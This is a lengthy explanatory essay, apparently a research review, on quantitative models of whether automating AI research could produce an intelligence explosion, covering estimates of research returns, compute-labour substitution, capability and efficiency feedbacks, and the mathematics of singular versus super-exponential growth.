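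*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had already looked for this effect by allowing the exponents to change over time. It found that they hardly changed and left the effect out of its main results. Many later estimates of r rely on that paper's figure of threefold annual growth in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also use this figure, but they consider the newer evidence for scale dependence conclusive.

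The difference is large enough to change the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues list several published rates of efficiency growth, and if research inputs triple every year, these rates give the following values of r:

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, assuming no scale effect | 3-fold | 1.00 |
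| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Gains that required growing hardware shouldn't count towards the r of a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing estimates are too high because they include such gains. That seems right but incomplete, and we don't know how large the overestimate is. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because compute was growing. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that help at a fixed size, and might find new ones.

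A laboratory could reduce this uncertainty by training models of several fixed sizes with the algorithms of several past years, and measuring how much compute the newer algorithms save at each size. If the savings at a constant size were nearly as large as in the historical record, the confounding would be minor.

### Efficiency in training and in use

The derivation assumed that doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers. This is correct if A measures how efficiently a trained model runs. But the existing estimates of r for AI mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model to a given standard. Better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same compute, which isn't the same as running twice as many copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional number of extra researchers,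 and admit that this is questionable.

We can relax the assumption. Say that each doubling of A increases the effective amount of research labour by m doublings. Then L is proportional to A^m, the growth exponent becomes 1 + mλ − β, and progress accelerates if

r × m > 1

If r is 1.2 and m is 0.8, the product is 0.96 and progress slows down. But m could also be above 1, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, a more capable model could be worth far more than a proportional increase in the number of researchers.

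Changing the scale used to measure software can change r without changing r × m. If software is measured by the square of A, it doubles twice as often, so r is twice as large. But each doubling on the new scale adds half as many doublings of research labour, so m is half as large and r × m stays the same. The threshold of 1 applies to r alone only if a doubling on the chosen scale means a doubling of research labour. That is a reason to measure AI software by how much research it can do on fixed hardware.

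### Whether past returns will last

An intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1 after a laboratory has automated its research, but the estimates come from years when people did nearly all of it. The value of r may not stay the same. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress must eventually reach physical limits, so r must at some point fall below 1.

Davidson and Houlden build such a limit into their model. They subtract a fixed amount from r each time software efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. They guess that the ceiling is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the level at which AI can fully automate AI research. With their median r of 1.2 and a ceiling 10 orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, r falls by 0.036 per doubling and drops below 1 after five or six. Progress therefore accelerates only until software is about 46 times more efficient,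 then slows down with most of the possible improvement still to come.

The steady decline is a guess, and r might instead stay high until close to the ceiling. But because a steady decline is possible, an r slightly above 1 is weak evidence for a long explosion.

Jones's equation may also fail when growth is very fast. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve double-digit rates or far higher. The equation doesn't limit how much work can be done in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. In practice, some discoveries have to come before others, and experiments take time. Ord objects to using a power law at all.

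### When the range includes 1

In the table of estimates, only the language-model range lies entirely above 1, and that range depends on counting authors and on efficiency data from a period of rapid growth in compute. The chess range includes 1 but is mostly below it. These figures are not enough to conclude whether a fully automated laboratory would accelerate.

The ranges are also so wide that most decisions about AI would differ between the two ends. Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings would take almost 14 years at the lower end and 13 months at the upper end.

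Near the threshold, however, the exact value of r makes little difference at first, as in the chain-reaction example. Ten doublings take 47 months if r is 0.95 and 35 months if r is 1.05, though only the second case counts as acceleration.

An r above 1 isn't enough for an intelligence explosion either. Erdil and colleagues' highest estimate, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their efficiency doubled only about every two years, but the estimate is high because the number of people publishing on them grew by only about 9% a year, compared with almost 90% in computer vision. Nobody expects an explosion in SAT solvers, because a better solver doesn't do the research that produces the next one. Since r describes what would happen if software did the research that improves it, a definition based on r also needs a condition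 like Cotra's full automation.

Better data could narrow the estimates before that happens. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. This gap is becoming more important, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same compute. An answer of 1.4 times as much would mean a λ of about 0.5, which can't be estimated from the growth rates alone.

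Once a laboratory has automated its research, an observer could measure r directly, rather than infer it from history, by holding the hardware fixed and timing each doubling of efficiency. The second doubling would probably do little to distinguish the two cases in the first table, since it takes 3.5 months in one and 4.8 months in the other, and noisy measurements could easily confuse them. The fifth takes 2.3 months in one case and 8 months in the other, so even an error of 40% in either figure wouldn't make one look like the other.

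## Conditions when compute and human labour are scarce

The calculation behind r assumes that researchers' work is the only input to research. Under that assumption, a laboratory that runs ten times as many AI researchers gets ten times as much research effort, even if they share the same chips for experiments and have to wait for people to do whatever AI can't. Chan and colleagues list shortages of compute and human labour among the frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion. If either shortage is severe, progress can slow down even when r is above 1.

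### How easily labour replaces compute

A laboratory that is short of compute might make up for it with more thought, by designing better experiments and running only the most promising ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, they can't replace each other at all, like cars and drivers in a taxi firm.

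The usual formula for research effort, F, is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how F changes if both weights are one half, K stays at 1, and AI multiplies L.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
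| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, but this ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83) and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A limit of that size would rule out endless acceleration, but a laboratory near it would still make decades of progress in a year.

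Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation and worked out when growth becomes explosive with hardware fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r × (1 − γ) > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β means that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant human staff could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

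The condition is already hard to meet in the middle case. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which leaves a weight of one third for labour. Their r of 1.89 for language models then becomes 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1. So the value of σ may matter more than disagreements about r.

### Four laboratories and two answers

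Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

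They then measured the second input as the number of near-frontier experiments that the available compute could support, rather than the amount of compute. A new training method may need to be tested on a model nearly as large as the best existing one, and those models have been growing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two inputs cannot substitute for each other.

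The same purchases can give different values of σ, depending on whether we count compute or frontier-sized experiments. Suppose a laboratory's staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a quarter of its earlier level, and the laboratory buys 16 times as much. The quantity of compute rose by the square of the factor by which its price fell, so σ is 2. But suppose a frontier training run now also needs 16 times as much compute. Each frontier-sized experiment then costs four times as much as before, and the laboratory still runs the same number of them, so σ is 0.

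Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the result. It changed the result a great deal, which counts against the first estimate, based on raw compute. But the second estimate rests on weaker data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, so it partly builds a σ near zero into the data. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

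The two versions differ over whether small experiments show what works at large scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might get better at it with more research. If a laboratory learns to test ideas at a thousandth of frontier size, the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. That is a one-time gain, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolation, the effect would be the same as a growing supply of chips.

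### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli models a shortage of human labour. The laboratory in this model has a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running AI. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Tasks are complements, so doing one extremely well doesn't make up for neglecting another.

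The table shows the results of the model's formula for a laboratory with 100 people and a σ of 0.5 between tasks. It measures AI labour by the number of researchers the AI could replace on the tasks it can do, and total research output on the same scale.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 people | AI labour worth 9,900 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,500 |
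| 99% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it 11 times as efficient raises output by just 10%, because the 100 people still have to do the other half. If efficiency stays low, raising capability from 90% to 99% of tasks does not increase output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. The laboratory needs both improvements to reach 10,000.

Tadepalli therefore uses two measures of returns where earlier work used only r. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns are the number of times the laboratory's maximum output with unlimited AI labour doubles for each doubling of that effort. In the example, this maximum is 400 if AI can do half the tasks and 10,000 if it can do 90% of them. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. Progress can keep accelerating in this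 model even though AI never takes over every task, so acceleration does not require a closed loop.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The estimate of efficiency returns compares growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency growth rate is a weighted average of four measures. Half the weight is on the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Efficiency on this measure rose 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of better hardware. Three measures of training efficiency share the other half. One of them counts only gains that don't depend on scale, which totalled 2.6-fold over the whole period from 2012 to 2023.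 Efficiency returns would be 1.36 using only the first measure and about 0.1 using only the scale-independent one, so the central estimate is close to 1 partly because of how the measures are weighted.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values for the model's six inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from years when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't produce the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. But it may understate what an AI with better research judgement than any person could do, because it treats that judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

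The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing exactly how fast time horizons are growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty, even though this is one of the most closely watched figures in AI.

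### From time horizons to automated tasks

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead infers the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizons, using three assumptions. The first is that difficulty depends only on how long a task takes a skilled person, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can do every task of up to eight hours and no longer ones. The second is that tasks count in proportion to the hours they take. The third is that above four hours, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work that still needs people, which Tadepalli estimates at 60%.

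The 60% comes from only 15 tasks in METR's test suite, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers it to 30%, and data from a study of open-source programmers raises it to 73%. Applying any of these figures to research projects that last for months is a long extrapolation. METR also chose its tasks to test models, so their mix of lengths may not match the mix in a laboratory.

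The assumption about difficulty is also doubtful. Deciding which of two experiments to run may take a senior researcher five minutes and still be beyond a model that can write code for a day. If short decisions like this occur throughout the work, extending models' time horizon will automate less of it than the formula implies.

Anthropic's ratings of its own research work provide a rough check. Between March and August 2026, the share of that work needing more than high-level human supervision fell from 99% to 74%. With Tadepalli's inputs, the time horizon doubles every 131 days, or a little more than once in those five months, and the human share should have fallen to about 35%. Anthropic's figures fit if each doubling automates only about 22% of the remaining work, which would make capability returns about 0.95 instead of 3.45, just below the threshold.

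This check covers only one company over five months, and Anthropic's rating is stricter than asking whether AI can do a task at all. Companies may also take time to hand over work that AI can already do, so the share could catch up later. Still, the check suggests that capability is a less secure part of the case for an explosion than the estimate of 3.45 implies.

### Self-sustaining acceleration in measurable parts

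Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to model individual research tasks. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. To test for it, they multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

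Each of the three is an elasticity, the percentage rise in one thing that follows from a 1% rise in another. The return to research is r. The other two measure how much better algorithms make models more capable, and how much more capable models add to research. The product of these two plays the same role as m in the previous section, the number of doublings of research labour from one doubling of efficiency. This product doesn't depend on the scale used for capability, so researchers can disagree about what one unit of capability is and still agree on whether progress is accelerating by itself.

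In a first calculation, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume r is 1, so acceleration sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

A comparison of two Claude models gives an estimate of how much each point adds in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is an average gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. An average of 15% would have required their productivity to rise more than ninefold.

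Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback was probably well short of the threshold on average over this period. But it may have been stronger recently. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and Chan and colleagues consider it likely that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

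Defining an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining acceleration separates causes better than defining it by a growth curve, because the definition depends on what would happen if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. It doesn't require the acceleration to be large or to last, so a growth rate that rose only from 50% to 51% a year would qualify. Tadepalli's definition requires acceleration to continue however advanced the technology becomes, but nobody can observe that.

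Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to be short "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stop until AI could also improve the other process. They also warn that AI might quickly get better at improving algorithms while its wider abilities improve slowly, so a test needs to specify which capabilities have to accelerate.

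### What laboratories could report

The middle quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model than others. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

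The spending figures could help test a claim about feedback against a company's accounts. Under these assumptions, one index point raises research effort by the extra AI labour it is worth, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Existing estimates value a point at roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would therefore have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the higher figure is right, and practically all of it if the lower one is. These shares are rough because the estimates date from 2023 and combine two separate studies.

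A laboratory could learn how well labour and compute replace each other by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of both. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest either varying AI labour instead of human labour or asking managers about doubling compute, doubling the number of researchers, and doubling both.

The managers' answers are unlikely to settle the matter, because a change as small as a doubling shows how much an input matters now but not how soon adding more of it stops helping. With the equal weights used earlier, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. Few managers could estimate the effect accurately enough to tell these apart. With 100 times the labour, research effort is multiplied by 2 if σ is 0.5 and by 30 if σ is 2.

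### Easy discoveries and several sectors

AI may also run out of discoveries it can make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that can reach only the lower apples on a tree. Suppose there are 100 apples and a robot can reach 40. It picks them quickly and cheaply, but a second robot of the same height then has nothing left within reach. Only people or a taller robot can pick the next 20.

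In this model, each new generation of AI produces a jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration. The jumps can still become self-sustaining if there are enough improvements just beyond the current agents' abilities. Enough here means that each doubling of the agents' time horizon improves AI enough to more than double the next generation's horizon.

The evidence up to mid-2026 mostly fits the model. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Four recent records were credited partly to AI. Cunningham and Shetty describe two AI contributions that each saved about 1%, whereas one human invention saved 21%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later METR experiment on the same kind of task, in which an agent found improvements cheaply at first but almost stopped finding them after spending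 a few thousand dollars. AI systems have improved since then, and the model predicts that they will find more before stopping. If a second run of the same agent found as much as the first, that would count against the model.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let hardware vary in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

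*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same economists, finds that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for an explosion. Automating a task in hardware research helps about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. However, the 13% figure assumes a σ of 1 between tasks, so the tasks that only people can do never become a hard limit. With a lower σ, extra AI workers would add less and less, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. Just above the threshold, an explosion could still take many decades. It also wouldn't be a software intelligence explosion, because better and more plentiful chips would help cause it.

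### Experiments on compute, scale and data

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from models and historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. With equal weights on compute and labour, a team with a tenth of the usual compute would produce about 18% of the usual research effort if σ is 0.5, 32% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. A result above 43% would suggest that compute matters less than equal weights imply.

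Varying AI labour would come closer to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI labour grows while compute stays fixed. A laboratory could give 1, 10 or 100 agents the same problem and the same total compute for experiments. If 100 agents made hardly more progress than 10, either compute would be the bottleneck or the agents would have run out of easy discoveries. Repeating the trial with more compute would distinguish the two, because extra compute should increase progress only if compute was the bottleneck.

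Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. A laboratory could take 50 improvements found on small models and test them on models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. If most of the gains persisted, small experiments would be a good guide to large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, in which labour replaces compute easily, would become more credible. If many of the gains disappeared, researchers would need experiments close to frontier size, and the second estimate would look more realistic.

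Another proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data by training models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data, to see which saves more compute. Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely if most of the gain came from data. The strength of this effect should depend on the field. Chan and colleagues point out that models can generate and check their own practice material in mathematics and coding, whereas biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

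Testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run such tests.

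## Growth rates, infinite growth and the time each cycle takes

Definitions based on the shape of the growth curve require a pattern of growth and leave its cause open. They are not easy to test, although they seem to require only watching how fast AI improves, not the frontier-scale experiments that most people can't run. Some require a percentage growth rate that keeps rising, and others require growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. These conditions are different, but they are easy to confuse because any p above 1 produces both in the power-law model, dA/dt = kA^p.

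### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones named the two conditions in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek adopted the same terms in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II singularity and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I.

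A Type I explosion can be slow. Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves by a steady 2% a year. If we ignore wear and tear, the economy grows by 2% plus the share of output invested times the output from each unit of capital. With an investment share of 20% and an initial output of 0.3 per unit of capital, growth is 8% a year at first, 14% after 35 years and 26% after 70. The growth rate never stops rising, so it meets the Type I condition even though machines do no research. If machines do all the research instead, and existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, the same framework produces a Type II explosion.

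### How long it takes to reach infinity

Suppose the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small rise in capability, dA, then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

As long as f(A) is always positive, growth is singular if this integral is finite. If the integral is infinite, A eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same condition and calls it the Osgood condition.

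The table compares three choices of f(A). In each case, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year. For the middle column, we add 1 to the logarithm so that the equation works from a starting value of 1. Adding 1 only changes the units.

| Level of A | Years if dA/dt = A | Years if dA/dt = A log A | Years if dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.999 |
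| 1 million | 13.8 | 2.7 | 0.999999 |
| 1 followed by 100 zeros | 230 | 5.4 | just under 1 |
| Infinity | never | never | 1 |

The difference comes from how quickly the doublings get shorter. If dA/dt = A, every doubling takes 8.3 months. If dA/dt = A², the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to 12 months. If dA/dt = A log A, they take 6.3, 4.1, 3.1 and 2.4 months. These also shrink towards zero, but only about as fast as the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., so their total grows without limit.

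So growth can be super-exponential without being singular. Moravec (2003) had already found this case in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, and showed that squaring the logarithm makes growth singular again. Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because they benefit a little from one another's work. But the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow among equations of the form dA/dt = f(A).

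Outside mathematics, the distinction may not matter much. In the middle column, a million doublings would take about 13 and a half years, and almost everyone would call that an explosion even though A was still finite.

### Why a fixed cycle rules out infinity

These equations assume that each gain in capability speeds up research immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound has to cross the room before the system can amplify it again. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. The steps in AI research are often much longer, because developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one.

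Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with one that proceeds in steps:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² and each cycle lasts a year, capability starting from 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version would reach infinity after one year, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

This is true for any choice of f(A). Only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so their total is finite. The same is true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

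Doubling times can hide this. In the example, capability doubles once in the first year and almost 11 times in the fifth, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and then 1.1 months. Someone who saw only those figures might extrapolate to a date when doublings take no time, even though every cycle still takes a year.

Other models of delayed feedback give the same result. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that any fixed delay prevents infinite growth in their version of the economists' equation. If r is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually multiplies by about r during each delay, so growth is still super-exponential.

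In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculated a limit on how fast the effect of a small extra improvement can grow. His "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. Above 1, the effect grows from cycle to cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, it can at most double every six months. Hiring more researchers or buying more compute brings a laboratory closer to this limit, but raises the limit only if it shortens the cycle or strengthens the feedback.

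### When the cycles get shorter

Singular growth is still possible if the cycles shrink towards zero. Ord calls the length of a cycle its generation time and proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can't exceed its starting level plus that total, however many cycles there are. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date. Capability then passes any given level after finitely many cycles, and so before that date.

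Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a model from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and so on. The total is

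2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

If speed doubles each cycle, the cycles take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which add up to four years. Each doubling adds at least as much speed as the last, so speed grows without limit and becomes infinite after those four years. Speed can become infinite in a finite time even if it doesn't double each cycle. If the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the cycles take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total has no limit.

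Solomonoff's original equations also include spending on AI, which enlarges the community of computer scientists. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of that community. He measured time from the point when machines reach roughly human ability. If a year's spending could then buy machines equal to the entire human community, the equations would reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. The equations are continuous, so they leave out the time needed to design and build each new generation of chips.

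The theorem also applies to laboratory B from the comparison of closed and open loops, whose models took 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months to produce. Each interval is three quarters of the one before, so if the pattern continued forever, the intervals would add up to 48 months. Each model improves on the last by the same percentage, so the gains within those 48 months would have no limit, and the laboratory's growth would be singular even with people still in the loop.

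But whether growth is singular under the theorem can have little to do with how fast it is. Two of Ord's examples show this, set here to start at A = 1 with a first cycle of one year. In the first, the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. After 25 months A has 620 digits, yet the growth isn't singular because the cycle times add up to infinity. In the second, the cycle times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the cycles add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. This growth is singular, but A takes about 101 years to reach infinity and is still only about 70 after 50 years. A definition that requires singular growth would count the slow case as an intelligence explosion and exclude the fast one, which seems backwards.

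### What a finite record can show

Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Ord points out that capability then never becomes infinite, even though rising growth rates imply singular growth in the power-law model. The table compares this pattern with a singular curve that also starts with 10% growth.

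| Month | Non-singular: growth | Non-singular: level | Singular: growth | Singular: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.3 | 11% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.7 | 12.5% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 60% | 5.8 | 20% | 2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 34 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 67 | 100% | 11 |
| 11 | 110% | 141 | unlimited | infinite |

For the first nine months, the singular curve accelerates more slowly than the other curve, so an observer who took faster acceleration as the sign of a coming singularity would choose the wrong one.

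Longer or more accurate records don't remove the problem. Whether the integral is finite depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and observers see only part of that range. Suppose growth at one laboratory follows dA/dt = A² exactly until A reaches 1,000 and is exponential from then on. That growth was never singular. Another laboratory could grow exponentially up to 1,000 and switch to A² afterwards, and its growth would be singular. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He still counts it as some evidence for an explosion if the speed of progress rises more than proportionally with capability.

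Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose estimating from logged data how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability, and describe this as a way to falsify predictions of a singularity. This works only if the measured slope also holds at capability levels nobody has reached. Their physical limits are a better basis for ruling out a singularity, because a cap on power or memory bandwidth can apply at every level of capability. But ruling out a singularity doesn't make a laboratory safe, because it might still become a thousand times more capable within those limits.

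If we assume a form for the equation, a modest amount of data can be informative. Li and colleagues worked out how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a constant rate of discovery from an accelerating one. If we use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and assume each improvement raises capability by 10%, the formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% chance of either kind of error. In the accelerating case, the 29th would arrive after about 11 months on average, and capability would become infinite after about 17. However, the observer has to know the starting rate and the size of the acceleration, and see every improvement when it happens. The test also assumes that acceleration will continue once it starts.

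Even an observer who knew every parameter couldn't predict the date exactly, because discoveries come at irregular intervals. In this example the standard deviation is about 14% of the time remaining, or 2.3 months when 17 months remain and 2.3 days when 17 days remain.

A prediction of infinite growth can fail because growth stops following the assumed curve, as happened with world population. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity at a finite date, which they calculated as 13 November 2026. But the population stopped following it in about 1970, according to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009).

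### A model that fits for a while

Sandberg defends singular models against economists who reject any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. He replies that nobody expects these models to hold all the way to infinity. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. He thinks we should judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. Solomonoff likewise warned that an infinity usually means the equations are breaking down, but he thought it very likely that the scientific community, including machines, would grow at least a hundredfold before that happened.

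This is a good defence of the models. Suppose that A follows dA/dt = A² but has a ceiling of 1,000, so that growth slows in proportion to the room left below it. Starting from 1, A takes almost a year to reach 100, which is less than two days longer than it would take without the ceiling. The singular model would be very accurate over that range, even though its prediction of infinity was false.

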